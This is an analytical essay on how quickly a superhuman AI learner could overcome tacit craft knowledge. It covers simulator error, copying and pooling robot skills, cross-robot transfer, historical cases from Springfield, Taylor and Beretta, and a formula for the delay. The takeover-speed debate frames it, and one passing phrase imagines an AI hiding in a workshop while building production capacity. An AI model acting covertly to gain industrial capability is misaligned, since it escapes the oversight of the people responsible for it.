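Contact between solid objects is a common source of error in simulation. A fraction of a millimetre or a film of grease can determine whether a peg slides into a hole or jams. Soft materials such as cloth and granular ones such as powder are difficult to simulate because they can take so many shapes. A powder may also flow or clog depending on its moisture and how tightly it is packed. *VLAW* names frequent contact and soft objects as the cases in which world models lose physical accuracy.

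A model can also become inaccurate after engineers fit it, because the equipment changes. Parts wear, and deposits slowly narrow pipes, which is called fouling. A controller can be sensitive to changes in its equipment. An earlier OpenAI controller had turned a plain block to the required position an average of 18.8 times in a row. When Akkaya and colleagues reran it after modifying the hand and its surroundings, the average fell to 4.0. The second figure comes from only ten trials, but the drop is large. Regular measurements can correct for gradual change, as in a digital twin, so wear and fouling require continuing work but are not a permanent obstacle.

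People are harder to model because they respond to what the machine does. Swift did not account for its opponents, and four of its ten defeats followed a collision with one. Reed's argument that nobody can simulate a market's preferences concerns the same problem on a much larger scale. An AI that had to get along with a plant's staff would face it too.

Small simulator errors add up over a long task. Suppose a simulator has a 1 per cent chance of going seriously wrong at each step. Then 67 per cent of simulated 40-step attempts stay realistic, but only about 2 per cent of 400-step attempts do. A capable learner may also discover actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. This problem gets worse as the learner gets better at searching, unless it tests its discoveries on real equipment.

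### Whether a simulator returns only what people put into it

Sceptics often say that a simulator can return only what was put into it. Information theory has an exact version of this, the data processing inequality. Let *W* be the real plant, *X* everything the engineers know and have measured, and *Y* any result that a computer calculates from *X* alone. If *I* stands for the amount of information that one thing carries about another, then

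*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*)

In the theorem that calculation can't add information about the plant, everything that follows from the engineers' knowledge counts as already known, however long it would take to work out. In practice, people don't know most of the consequences of what they know, and a simulator can show them some.

When Akkaya and colleagues built their simulated cube from sharp-edged pieces, its faces locked unless they were almost perfectly aligned. They bevelled the edges by 1.4 millimetres and the cube turned properly. Real cubes have rounded corners for the same reason, so a designer who had never handled one could have discovered this piece of craft in the simulator. Swift likewise found tighter turns than the champions flew, without being programmed to make them.

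A simulator can't supply unknown constants, though. Somebody would still have to measure the spare pump's pipe.

Whether a simulator can reveal a mechanism that nobody thought to include depends on the laws it starts from. A simulation of the TEA laser that treated the leads as perfect conductors would never have revealed the fault. But solving the equations of electromagnetism for the actual arrangement of parts, with the capacitor on the bench, would have shown that the pulse rose too slowly, even if nobody had suspected the lead. A simulator that works from more basic laws leaves out fewer effects if it is given the right shapes and materials, but it still couldn't include dirt on an electrode that nobody had looked at.

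### Better simulators and what they cost to run

A superhuman learner would probably write much better simulators than people do. It could apply everything in the physics textbooks, write the code quickly, notice which of its assumptions mattered most, and choose real measurements to settle them. OpenAI's staff were still improving their simulation during the months when the hand's controller trained, and much of that work was intellectual, so a faster mind could shorten it.

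Running an accurate simulator can also require too much computation. Many simulators divide space into small cells and time into short steps. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and typically requires twice as many time steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. Cells a tenth as wide take about 10,000 times as much work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the finer simulation would cost as much in about 23 years as the coarse one does now. Exact calculation from quantum mechanics is infeasible for everyday objects. Describing even 50 particles with two states each generally requires about 10^15 numbers, and each further particle doubles the total.

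A clever learner could reduce the computation by using a coarse model for most of a process and a fine one for the moment when two parts touch, or by training a fast neural network to imitate the fine model. Degrave and colleagues similarly chose a simulator that described the plasma's shape and current but left out how heat moves through it. Each shortcut is a guess about what can safely be ignored, and when the learner can't tell from theory whether the guess is right, it has to check it against the real machine.

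In the example of the ten laser rebuilds, simulation might save as many rebuilds as a good expert would, leaving three: one to measure, one to test the corrected design and one to confirm it. The learner would need at least one more rebuild each time the real laser revealed an important effect that the simulator lacked.

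## Copying a learned skill to many machines, and what does not copy

After one British laboratory got its TEA laser working, the next still needed its own visits, telephone calls and failed attempts. Samuel Slater took seven years to rise from apprentice to overseer in a cotton mill, and anyone replacing him would have had to learn the job in much the same way. A neural network's skill is much easier to pass on because engineers can copy its weights. A robot controller with three billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up six gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in 48 seconds.

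### Mortal and immortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) traces this difference to the hardware. Manufacturers make digital computers so precisely that the same model runs identically on different machines and survives the loss of any one of them. Hinton calls such a model immortal. A computer could instead work more like a brain and learn to exploit the quirks of its own components. It would use far less energy, but its knowledge would be mortal because that knowledge would not work on other hardware. A new machine would have to learn by imitating the old one's outputs, which Hinton calls "slow and painful".

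Digital copies can also learn separately and then combine what they have learned. They can pool their recordings and train on all of them, or they can pool the changes to their weights. If *n* copies start from the same weights *w*, and copy number *i* works out a change Δᵢ from its own experience, the shared model becomes

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

When copies of a model each take one small training step on equal amounts of data and then average their changes, the result is the same as one step on all the data together. Hinton thinks this sharing explains how chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

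Averaging the copies' weights works less well if the copies have trained apart for a long time. Suppose two networks have learned to grip and to lift, but one uses its first half for gripping and its second half for lifting, while the other does the reverse. Their average would mix gripping with lifting in both halves and might do neither. Engineers can avoid this by merging the copies often, or by pooling recordings instead of weights.

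Recordings have a weakness too, because watching someone else's experience may not be enough to learn how to act, as Genewein and colleagues point out. For example, if a recording shows a robot pressing harder just before a part jams, a learner could conclude that pressing causes jams, when the robot pressed because it already felt the part sticking. Copies can avoid much of this problem by sharing all their sensor readings.

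### Robots that pool their experience

Google researchers trained one network on the pooled grasping attempts of between 6 and 14 robot arms (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016, *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*). The arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick household objects out of bins in two months, and the network learned to predict whether a gripper movement would end in a successful grasp. The robots could check for themselves whether they had picked something up, so people only had to switch the system on and change the objects. If ten arms were working on average, a single arm would have needed about twenty months to make as many attempts.

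In tests with new objects, the failure rate fell from 47.5 per cent with the first eighth of the data to 17.5 per cent with all of it. More data may not explain the whole improvement, because the later attempts came from a better-trained network and included longer movements. The researchers updated the network only four times during the two months, so the 800,000 attempts formed only about five rounds, each dependent on the one before.

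O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained models on data from nine kinds of robot arm. On five tasks for which laboratories had little data of their own, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the laboratories' own models. A larger model also gave a Google robot skills that only another kind of robot had practised. The Google robot succeeded in 75.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.3 per cent without the pooled data. Without the other robot's recordings, the rate fell to 42.8 per cent, so much of the skill probably came from that robot. The researchers did not test any robot that was not already in the pool.

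*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a much larger group of up to 96 robots that shared one controller. People first taught the controller through demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised without further corrections, while operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. After a failure, the system took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searched all the robots' successes for moments with similar camera images and joint positions. It then trained the controller more heavily on what the robots had done at those moments, so one robot's success could help correct another's mistake.

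On phone packing, a multi-stage task, the controller improved from 95 successes in 120 trials to 118. Its success rates on the five tasks ranged from 93.3 to 99.2 per cent on two robots that had collected none of the training data. Larger fleets generally did better. Each robot practised for the same time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets collected more data. This supports the claim that more robots can learn more in a day, but an operator still had to judge every attempt.

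Adding robots doesn't always speed up learning. In *USER* (2026), four arms at two sites three kilometres apart learned together to put a peg in a hole. All four reached a 100 per cent success rate within about 43 minutes, which was about as long as a single arm needed. One possible reason the extra arms didn't save time is that each improvement to the controller depended on the one before.

A customer quoted on Physical Intelligence's website also says that each new version of the company's model has raised success rates and sped up work at the customer's sites. The company chose to publish this testimonial, and the customer still employs a team to step in remotely when a robot needs help.

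### Moving a skill to another robot

A robot given an exact copy of another robot's weights may not move in the same way. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, trained a controller on one robot arm with 50 demonstrations of moving a box from the floor to a desk. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time on that arm, but only 18 per cent on another arm of the same model. They attribute the difference to wear, manufacturing variation and small differences in setup, such as cable tension. In Hinton's terms, part of the skill was mortal, because it depended on the quirks of one arm.

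The remedy took less than a minute for each new arm. Lee and colleagues trained a second controller to specify how the robot's hand should move, instead of which command to send. They then had the new arm make ten short random movements and fitted a simple formula to the results:

command = *W* × desired movement + *b*

Here *W* and *b* are sets of numbers specific to that arm, which the system kept adjusting as the arm worked. With this translation, the new arm succeeded 84 per cent of the time, so most of the loss had come from poor calibration.

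A learned skill is harder to copy to a robot of a different design. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) replaced a six-jointed arm with a seven-jointed one in the same scene. *LAP* (2026) trained a model to describe robot movements in words as well as to make them, and the model then controlled three arms it had never been trained on. *SkelWAM* (2026) and the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) also report tests on unfamiliar robots.

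| Test | Change of robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Another arm of the same model | 98% before, 18% after, 84% with calibration |
| *VLMs are Native Action Models* | One arm of a different design | 63.9% before, 62.2% after |
| *LAP* | Three unfamiliar arms | Over 50% on average; publicly available models scored 0% |
| *SkelWAM* | Ten unfamiliar designs | 43.3% on average; the best rival method scored 7.1% |
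| *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* | Three unfamiliar designs | 42.9%, 22.8% and 5.9% |

These rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They show that today's controllers often keep part of a skill on an unfamiliar robot, but seldom enough for a factory. The controller in the second row did almost as well on the unfamiliar robot as on its original arm, but it failed more than a third of the time on both.

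Extra practice can recover some of the loss. With 20 demonstrations on a new arm, the *LAP* model got about halfway through hanging a roll of tape on a rack. Models trained in other ways needed about 2.5 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Developers can also give different robots a common way of representing movements. In *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), doing this for several kinds of robot hand raised the average success rate from 55 to 90 per cent.

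### Wear, local conditions and forgetting

A copied skill can stop working well on a machine after months of success. *Physical AI* (2026) gives worn gripper pads, a shifted camera and a warm motor as examples of changes that make the same command produce a different result. It recommends finding the cause before retraining, because retraining can teach the controller to compensate for a failing machine. In a fleet that pools its experience, that compensation could spread to healthy machines.

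Some faults are hard for the robot to notice. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of joint fault. If the motor control is off by an angle *δ*, a command to move the joint to angle *a* takes it to *a* + *δ*, and the joint's sensor correctly reads *a* + *δ*. If wear has shifted the sensor's zero point instead, the joint also ends up in the wrong place, but the sensor reads *a*. The robot then needs another measurement, such as a camera image, to detect the error.

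Conditions at a site also affect whether a copied skill works. Levine and colleagues trained their robots only on flat surfaces and expected them to do badly on shelves. In the invented chemical plant, an AI might learn to wait twenty minutes before sampling from the spare pump. A copy at another plant would keep that habit, but the pipe there might be shorter, or so long that twenty minutes was not enough.

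Training a copy for its new site can damage its existing skills, because different skills share the same weights. For example, a single weight *w* might serve two tasks, with an error of (*w* − 1)² on the first and (*w* − 3)² on the second. Training on the second task alone moves *w* from 1 to 3, which raises the error on the first from 0 to 4. Training on both tasks equally leaves *w* at 2, with an error of 1 on each. A large network usually has room for both skills, but the new training has to include something that preserves the old one, such as old recordings.

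*Physical AI* therefore recommends new physical trials of earlier tasks after every revision. For example, testing 1,000 skills 100 times each would take 100,000 trials. If each lasted a minute, 96 robots could finish in about 17 hours. That delay is modest for folding laundry, but skills with slower trials would take much longer to check. If an update goes wrong, an engineer can also restore the old weights, so the network need not lose a skill permanently.

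Developers have not solved the wider problem of continual learning. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a system in which robots improve a shared controller as they work, and the fleet of 96 robots shows how well this can work on a chosen task. But a new employee keeps learning new duties for years without anyone grading every attempt, and Patel estimated that AI would take 5 to 10 years to reach that standard. In the meantime, a developer can save all the recordings and train a new version every few months, but each copy would have to wait for the next version to get what the others had learned.

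### What ten thousand machines are worth

Pooled trials teach less when the machines have something in common. Suppose that 10,000 robots in one factory handle parts from a single, unusually smooth batch. They can't learn much about rough parts, however many attempts they make. The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly the results go together, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. If each result has variance *σ*², the variance of the average of *n* results is

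*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent results has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent machines that the fleet is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Machines | Worth if *ρ* = 0.001 | Worth if *ρ* = 0.01 | Worth if *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

So even with a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 machines are equivalent to about 99 independent ones. Adding more machines can never raise this number above 1/*ρ*, which is 100 here.

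A learner can get around this limit by spreading the machines out. If it put 100 machines at each of 100 unrelated sites, and only machines at the same site were correlated, the 10,000 machines would provide as much information as about 5,000 independent ones. A company with customers in many industries could do this more easily than an AI hiding in one workshop. The limit also matters less for comparisons. If half the robots in the factory try one grip and half try another, the smooth batch affects both halves, so the learner can still find out which grip is better for smooth parts.

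Copies can also fail together. If 100 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading a gauge, they will almost never all misread it at once. But 100 identical copies that see the same image and make no random choices will all read it correctly or all make the same mistake. Carlini's 16 copies of Claude similarly all ran into the same bug. Once somebody finds the mistake, though, one update can correct every copy.

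The number of robots also limits what copies of a skill can do. With 96 welding robots, a million copies of a welding skill can make only 96 welds at a time, and building robots takes far longer than copying a file. An AI could direct human welders instead, but each of them would still have to practise.

### Which delays copying would have removed

Copying a skill means it doesn't have to be taught again, but it still has to be learned the first time. In the historical cases, delays came from both first-time learning and reteaching, as well as from secrecy and construction.

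| Delay | Where it mainly came from | What would have remained if the skill could be copied |
|---|---|---|
| The Canadians' work on the first TEA laser | First acquisition | All of it |
| The two years for which the laser stayed classified | Secrecy | All of it, unless someone leaked the copy |
| British groups' failures to repeat the laser | Teaching again | Making the parts and adjusting each laser |
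| The twenty years before Western laboratories repeated the sapphire measurements | Partly teaching again, in an unknown proportion | Whatever had other causes, such as low priority |
| The Soviet Union's four years to copy the American bomb | Relearning and building an industry | Building the industry |
| Livermore's two failed tests | First acquisition, because the designs were new | Most of it |
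| Rhode Island's failed cotton mills before Slater | Teaching again | Building the machines |

Several of the most famous delays came at least partly from having to teach a skill again to new people, which favours the view that tacit knowledge would delay an AI only briefly. But a network can copy a skill only from another network that has it. The first AI to try to build a TEA laser would have been in the same position as the British groups, because the people who had the skill were in Canada and no network had it. The AI would have had to learn from them or through its own attempts before it could pass the skill on as a file.

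In the earlier illustration, the first laser took thirty weeks, or thirteen with an expert's help. A second laboratory that received a copy of the skill might need only one three-week build, to fit the design to its own parts. But copying saves no time if the AI needs only one laser.

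## Redesigning production so that it needs less craft skill

A learner doesn't have to acquire a craft skill if it can change the product, the tools or the process so that nobody needs the skill. The laser builders who copied the metal frame did this without meaning to, because the frame kept the lead short. A manufacturer could sell the capacitor, lead and electrodes as one rigid unit, so that no buyer could lay them out wrongly. Factories have been redesigning work this way for two centuries, and the records show how long it took and how much skill remained.

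### Making gun parts that fit any gun

In 1800, American gunsmiths made a musket's lock, or firing mechanism, by filing each part until it worked with the others, so a part from one lock seldom fitted another. From 1815, the US Army's Ordnance Department wanted parts that would fit any musket of the same model. *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (Malone, Raber and colleagues, 1989) describes how the government's armory at Springfield, Massachusetts, tried to make them.

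In 1828 two inspectors took apart five Springfield locks that were eight or nine years old and tried to swap the parts. The sear, a catch that holds the mechanism ready to fire, worked in 14 of its 20 possible swaps, the hammer in three and the priming pan in none. By 1849, 34 years after the effort began, the parts were so alike that workers could harden them before putting a lock together, even though hardened parts are difficult to adjust with a file.

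The armory relied on gauges, pieces of metal made to the correct shape or size, and on machines that cut each forged blank roughly to shape. File marks on surviving locks show that workers still brought the parts to their final size by hand throughout the nineteenth century. The filing improved most. Early in the century, the dimensions of the same part varied by about 3 per cent from lock to lock, but by the 1880s they varied by less than 0.3 per cent. Malone and colleagues conclude that Springfield achieved interchangeability in the 1840s mainly because it had trained many skilled filers.

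Gauges and machines changed what a filer had to know. He no longer had to plan the shape of a part or remove much metal, but he had to feel when it fitted the gauge to within about a thousandth of an inch. Filing took up 23 per cent of production labour in both 1811 and 1864, and 11 per cent in 1898. Some hand filing may have continued until 1931. A new group of skilled workers, called jobbers, resharpened the cutters and made the fixtures that held parts in the machines.

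Gauges also did not replace every skill. To harden a part properly, a worker had to judge its temperature by experience, and about half of the muskets inspected in 1828 had lock plates that were too soft. The armory had no trained metallurgist until 1917.

Taxpayers covered much of the cost of developing interchangeable parts. The War Department ordered more than 37,000 copies of one rifle with interchangeable working parts from its designer, John Hall, and another gunmaker, Simeon North, according to *Financial History* (2023). Until the Civil War, interchangeable guns were no cheaper than those the army could buy from contractors. In *Money and the Market and the Military Origins of the American System*, Trebat (2023) argues that firms seeking a profit would not have paid for decades of such work, and that makers of consumer goods adopted the methods only after the military had refined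 them. Stewart Brand estimates in *Maintenance* that it took over a century to reach the uniformity Henry Ford needed for the Model T.

The sewing-machine company Singer also grew very large without removing the craft from production. In the 1850s its workers made machines by hand, and the company concentrated on advertising and selling by instalments. In 1863 it hired an expert in the new methods. According to Financial History, he spent 17 years building special tools before Singer had interchangeable parts, and by then it was selling half a million machines a year. The historian David Hounshell, in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984), found that Singer still employed fitters with files in the early 1880s. An AI learner might likewise produce at scale while still relying on much of the craft, if it could hire enough people who had it.

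### Twenty-six years of cutting metal

A machinist at a lathe has to decide how fast to turn the metal and how far to advance the tool with each turn. The American engineer Frederick Taylor wanted managers to make these decisions from tested rules. He and his colleagues experimented for 26 years and published the results in *On the Art of Cutting Metals* (1906). In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor said that the best speed depended on twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool.

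One of his results is still in textbooks. If *V* is the cutting speed and *T* is how long the tool lasts, then

*V* × *T*^*n* = *C*

where trials on the particular tool and metal supply the constants *n* and *C*. Taylor put *n* at about one eighth for rough cutting. A machinist who ran the lathe 10 per cent too fast would then wear out the tool in less than half the time, so small misjudgements were expensive.

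Taylor's team recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments and used ten experimental machines over the years. In the standard test, the tool cut for 20 minutes. If every experiment had been one such test, ten machines running day and night could have done all the cutting in six to ten weeks. Most of the 26 years therefore went on work other than cutting. Taylor said the hardest part was keeping eleven variables constant while he studied the twelfth. Interruptions also slowed the team, as did its own discoveries. Between 1898 and 1900 it developed a heat treatment that let tools do two to four times as much work, so the figures for older tools no longer applied.

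Even with the formulas, nobody could solve a twelve-variable problem in the middle of a job. The mathematicians Taylor consulted gave him little encouragement. His team looked for a quick method on and off for fifteen years, and at various times four or five men worked on it almost full time. The result was a special slide rule. *The Principles of Scientific Management* says a good mechanic could use it to find the answer in less than half a minute.

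Taylor claimed that a man with the slide rule, working on a job he had never seen, could easily outpace a machinist who had done it for ten years. He made his living by reorganising factories, so his claim is not independent evidence. But other workshops could easily check some of his team's findings. Makers of one kind of tool steel had warned customers never to put water on it, and Taylor's team cut about a third faster by cooling it with water. Like the laser builders who insisted on exact electrodes, the steelmakers had passed on a wrong rule. A learner that tests a craft's rules before copying them may develop better methods than the craft's own.

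The slide rule worked only if the tool had the right shape, so somebody still had to grind it. Taylor's paper, as reproduced in *Lesson 6 of Process Industrial Engineering ONLINE Course (Module)* (2020), sets a standard of 6 degrees for the angle that keeps the side of the tool from rubbing on the metal, but recommends 9 to 12 degrees in shops where machinists grind their own tools, presumably to allow for error. The shops Taylor reorganised used an automatic grinder or had a few specially trained men grind the tools using templates. Machinists still had to clamp the work firmly and listen for chatter, the vibration that forced them to cut more slowly.

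### Recording the machinist or programming from the drawing

After the Second World War, engineers tried two ways of running a machine tool without a machinist working the controls. Record-playback copied a machinist's skill by recording the machine's movements on tape while the machinist made one good part. The machine then repeated those movements. Numerical control was meant to do without that skill. A programmer calculated the movements from the engineering drawing, so nobody had to make the part by hand first.

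David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that numerical control won largely because managers wanted to take decisions away from machinists, and because the US Air Force, which paid for its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cared more about performance than cost. He also found that machinists still set up the work, noticed worn cutters, corrected mistakes in the programs and slowed or stopped the machine before it ruined a part.

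Technical reasons may explain more of the outcome than Noble allowed. A tape can record only a part that somebody can already make, and the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curved surfaces that were very hard to cut by hand. If an engineer changed a dimension, a programmer could change the numbers, but a machinist might have to make the part again to record a new tape. Noble may be right about managers' motives at the American firms he studied, but those motives may not be the main reason the method spread.

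Experience at the Italian gunmaker Beretta also suggests that numerical control need not take decisions away from the shop floor. Bohn and Jaikumar (2005), in *From Filing and Fitting to Flexible Manufacturing*, report that after Beretta adopted numerical control in 1976, managers no longer supervised the work itself, and operators needed the skill to experiment, whereas their predecessors had repeated fixed tasks. However, there were far fewer operators.

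Recording has since returned in robots that learn by imitating people. A tape from the 1940s repeated the same movements even if the next piece of metal sat slightly to one side, but a neural network can adjust the robot's movements to what its camera shows. An AI could therefore record people who have the craft skill, and program from a drawing when nobody does.

### Where the skill went

Beretta has made guns for about 500 years under six systems of manufacture, so the systems can be compared within one firm. The table gives the approximate size of the smallest workable plant under each system. Line workers make the guns, and staff do the planning, engineering, programming and other support. Rework is the share of all work spent correcting earlier work.

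| System | Adopted at Beretta | Line workers | Staff | Rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose machine tools | 1810 | 40 | 0 | 80% |
| Interchangeable parts | 1860 | 130 | 20 | 50% |
| Taylor's methods | 1928 | 240 | 60 | 25% |
| Statistical control of quality | 1950 | 200 | 100 | 8% |
| Numerical control | 1976 | 50 | 50 | 2% |
| Computer-integrated manufacture | 1987 | 10 | 20 | 0.5% |

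By 1987 two-thirds of the workers were away from the line, up from none in 1810. This fits what happened at Springfield and in Taylor's shops, where skill moved to jobbers, tool grinders and planners. But the skilled work needed per gun also fell, because output per worker rose about 500-fold over the whole period. A few dozen people came to do what would once have taken thousands, so an AI making guns would have far fewer people to learn from or replace.

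The skills that remain may be harder to learn, however. A setter or programmer handles the cases that the standard procedure doesn't cover, which have the fewest records. A firm can also misjudge which of these skills it still needs, as Ford apparently did with its senior engineers.

Beretta took about ten years to absorb each system, even though other firms had developed the technology first and Beretta could buy the machines and hire advisers. This seems to count against the short-delay view. But Bohn and Jaikumar explain that machines, jobs and management all had to change together. An AI that built a new plant would have no existing staff to retrain or old habits to break. Nobody knows how many of the ten years this would save, and the evidence comes from only one gunmaker.

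### Whether a superhuman learner would redesign faster

The early armories had to invent most of what they needed. Benjamin Prescott, Springfield's superintendent during the War of 1812, thought gun locks could not be made fully interchangeable until somebody found a tool material that did not wear out. A learner today can order the hard cutting tools, accurate measuring instruments and standard screws, bearings and motors that took much of the century before Ford to develop.

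Springfield's later history gives a rough idea of how much such a head start helps. After 1892 the armory began producing the Krag rifle, which had a more complicated mechanism than the old muskets and needed a different steel for its barrel, which caused new problems. Yet by 1895 the commandant reported that its parts were "practically interchangeable". The first attempt had taken 34 years, from 1815 to 1849, so the second was about ten times as fast. The comparison is loose, because the standard had changed and the commandant was judging his own factory, but the tools, gauges and trained workers left over from earlier models must have helped.

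A superhuman learner could also choose a design that avoids the difficult steps. Suppose that making a product takes ten steps, and that each step has a 30 per cent chance of needing a skill that nobody has written down. About 2.8 per cent of designs (0.7^10) would then need no such skill. A human team that considered three designs would probably not find one of these, but a learner that considered 100 unrelated designs would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one.

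It would also have to recognise which steps were difficult. If it spotted four out of five, then a step that looked easy would be easy with probability 0.7/0.76, and a ten-step design that looked easy throughout would be so with probability

(0.7 / 0.76)^10 ≈ 0.44

So more than half of the designs that looked safe would contain at least one surprise. The learner would have to build 2.3 designs on average to find one that had none. At three weeks per build, that would take about seven weeks. These numbers support the short-delay view, but they depend on the designs being unrelated. If every possible laser needs somebody to align its mirrors, considering more designs doesn't help.

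New methods bring unwritten problems. Bohn and Jaikumar say that when a disruptive technology arrives, a factory understands its process less well than before, because people have to work out the details again. A learner that replaced welding with glue would no longer need a welder, but it would have to find out how the glue behaved on a damp day. It therefore has a reason to prefer methods already in wide use, even when a newer one seems better in theory.

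Existing drawings can mislead a learner too. During the Second World War, more than half of some critical parts for Springfield's M1 rifle fell outside the limits on the drawings, but about 98 per cent of them passed the final test of whether they worked. The limits were stricter than necessary, and inspectors decided for themselves which faults mattered. The armory did not draw up an official list of acceptable deviations until 1953. An AI with all the drawings but no access to the inspectors would have thrown away thousands of good parts or spent months trying to make them more accurate.

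It could have discovered the mistake with a simple test, though. Malone and colleagues repeat a story from the First World War about a chief inspector in Pennsylvania who kept a rifle in his office that somebody had built entirely from rejected parts. It shot well. Firing one such rifle tests many of the limits at once, but it doesn't show how long the parts will last.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that machines will not have to work like people for long. Production needs dexterity today because people designed it for human hands. An AI could, for example, mount a drill directly on a robot's arm so no robot hand would have to grip it and pull a trigger. Ginkgo did something similar when it reformulated ingredients to suit its robots. Binder gives no measurements of how quickly anyone could redesign the rest of industry, and he notes that the machine tools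 needed to build more robots are in short supply.

Binder also considers what would happen if machines could not do some of the work. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This works if the remaining task is easy to learn, like carrying boxes. But the evidence from Springfield and Beretta suggests that it would more often be toolmaking, setting up machines or diagnosing faults, which someone who used to pack boxes would need time to learn. The limit on growth would then depend on how fast people or machines could learn these jobs.

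Redesign also requires some freedom to change the product. A rifle maker can alter the shape of the parts as long as the rifle works, but a physicist measuring how a sapphire vibrates can't replace the sapphire, though they can change how it hangs. A redesign also has to keep whatever made the original useful, which may be hard to specify if customers have never said what they like about it. Like machines that copy movements, redesign works best where success doesn't depend on who is judging it.

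The quickest redesign would often be to use parts that other firms already know how to make. An AI could send drawings to contract manufacturers and assemble the parts they delivered, much as Singer had its early parts made by job shops. It would then need little machining skill, and several suppliers could work at the same time. But those firms employ the setters, toolmakers and inspectors who now have the craft skill, and the AI would depend on them until it or its machines could do their work.

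## Which assumptions give weeks and which give decades

A learner that lacks a skill has to get hold of equipment, run its trials and then build up production. The whole delay is roughly

*T* = *A* + *R*(*c* + *d*) + *B*

where the letters mean the following:

- *A* is the time it takes to get equipment, materials and people.
- *R* is the number of rounds of trials.
- *c* is the cycle time.
- *d* is the time the learner spends thinking between rounds.
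- *B* is the time it takes to build up to the required scale.

Two things limit how small *R* can be, and the larger of them counts:

*R* = the larger of *D* and *I* / (*n* × *b*)

Here *D* is the number of dependent rounds, *I* is how many bits of information the learner lacks, *n* is the number of independent trials per round, and *b* is how many bits each trial yields.

The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real projects. It may overestimate *T* because it assumes each stage ends before the next begins, although a firm can pour a factory's foundations while its engineers are still testing. It may also underestimate *T*, because only a learner that designed every trial perfectly would need as few as *I* / (*n* × *b*) rounds.

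### Three worked cases

The numbers in these three cases are invented, and all three assume that thinking takes no time. In the first, the learner wants a better mixture for a chemical reaction that finishes overnight. It needs 1,000 more bits of information and runs 100 one-bit trials a day, so it needs ten rounds, although only five have to be done in sequence. The second case is a long manufacturing process with 20 rounds, each of which depends on the one before. The third is a product that people can trust only after long use, such as a medical implant, and each of five successive designs has to survive for two years.

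| | Fast chemistry | Long manufacturing process | Product proved only by long use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, *A* | 14 days | 1 year | 2 years |
| Rounds, *R* | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Cycle time, *c* | 1 day | 60 days | 2 years |
| All the trials, *R* × *c* | 10 days | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| Build-up, *B* | 14 days | 1 year | 3 years |
| Total | 38 days | 5.3 years | 15 years |

The chemist's learner is short of equipment. If it could run 200 trials a day, it would need only five rounds and would finish in 33 days. Adding machines beyond that would save no more time, and in the other two cases adding any machines at all would save none.

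If a quicker test cut the manufacturing process's cycle time tenfold, to six days, the total would fall from 5.3 years to about 2.3. Access and construction would account for two of those years, so a second tenfold cut would save less than four months.

Because the terms add up, a delay of weeks requires all of them to be small, while one large term is enough for a delay of years. A delay of several decades needs more, such as twenty dependent rounds of two years each, or a rule that AI may practise only where firms have already adopted it. Kevin Kelly's argument about ageing research concerns *c*, and Narayanan's argument about adoption concerns *A* and *n*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to reduce both *R* and *c*, and to build faster tools that reduce *B*.

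### What faster thinking changes

Thinking faster changes only *d*. Suppose human researchers need 30 days between rounds to interpret the results and plan the next trials, and an AI needs no time. The AI would finish the fast chemistry in 38 days and the researchers in 338, so the AI would be about nine times as fast. The manufacturing process would take the AI 5.3 years and the researchers 6.9. On the implant, the AI would save five months out of more than 15 years.

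So it hardly matters whether a superintelligence thinks 100 or 10,000 times faster than people. In the manufacturing case, the slower one would take about six days longer.

Thinking *better* can change every other variable. A learner that picks more informative trials raises *b*. One that already knows the physics starts with a smaller *I*, and one that prepares for several possible results at once can complete more than one dependent round in a single cycle. A better thinker might also invent a quicker test, persuade a supplier to help, or redesign the product so that a factory is easier to build. The short-delay view relies on improvements like these, and their size is an empirical question that can't be settled from thinking speed.

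The choice of end point can matter more than either kind of improvement. In the chemistry case, a first success takes 24 days, because the learner can stop before the build-up. Confirming that the process fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 successes in a row, which would add another 30 days at 100 runs a day. Expanding to 1,000 plants would then take about ten more years if the number of plants could double only once a year. By comparison, a perfect learner that needed no trials would only cut the original 38 days to 28.

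### The assumptions in order of effect

The table below changes one assumption at a time in the manufacturing case. The learner lacks 1,000 bits and runs 100 one-bit trials per round, as in the chemistry case. The ranges are illustrative, and a wider range for access, for example, would move access up the list.

| Assumption | Favourable value and total | Unfavourable value and total | Slow total divided by fast |
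|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 6 days: 2.3 years | 2 years: 42 years | 18 |
| Dependent rounds | 10 or fewer: 3.6 years | 100: 18.4 years | 5 |
| Independent trials per round | 50 or more: 5.3 years | 10: 18.4 years | 3.5 |
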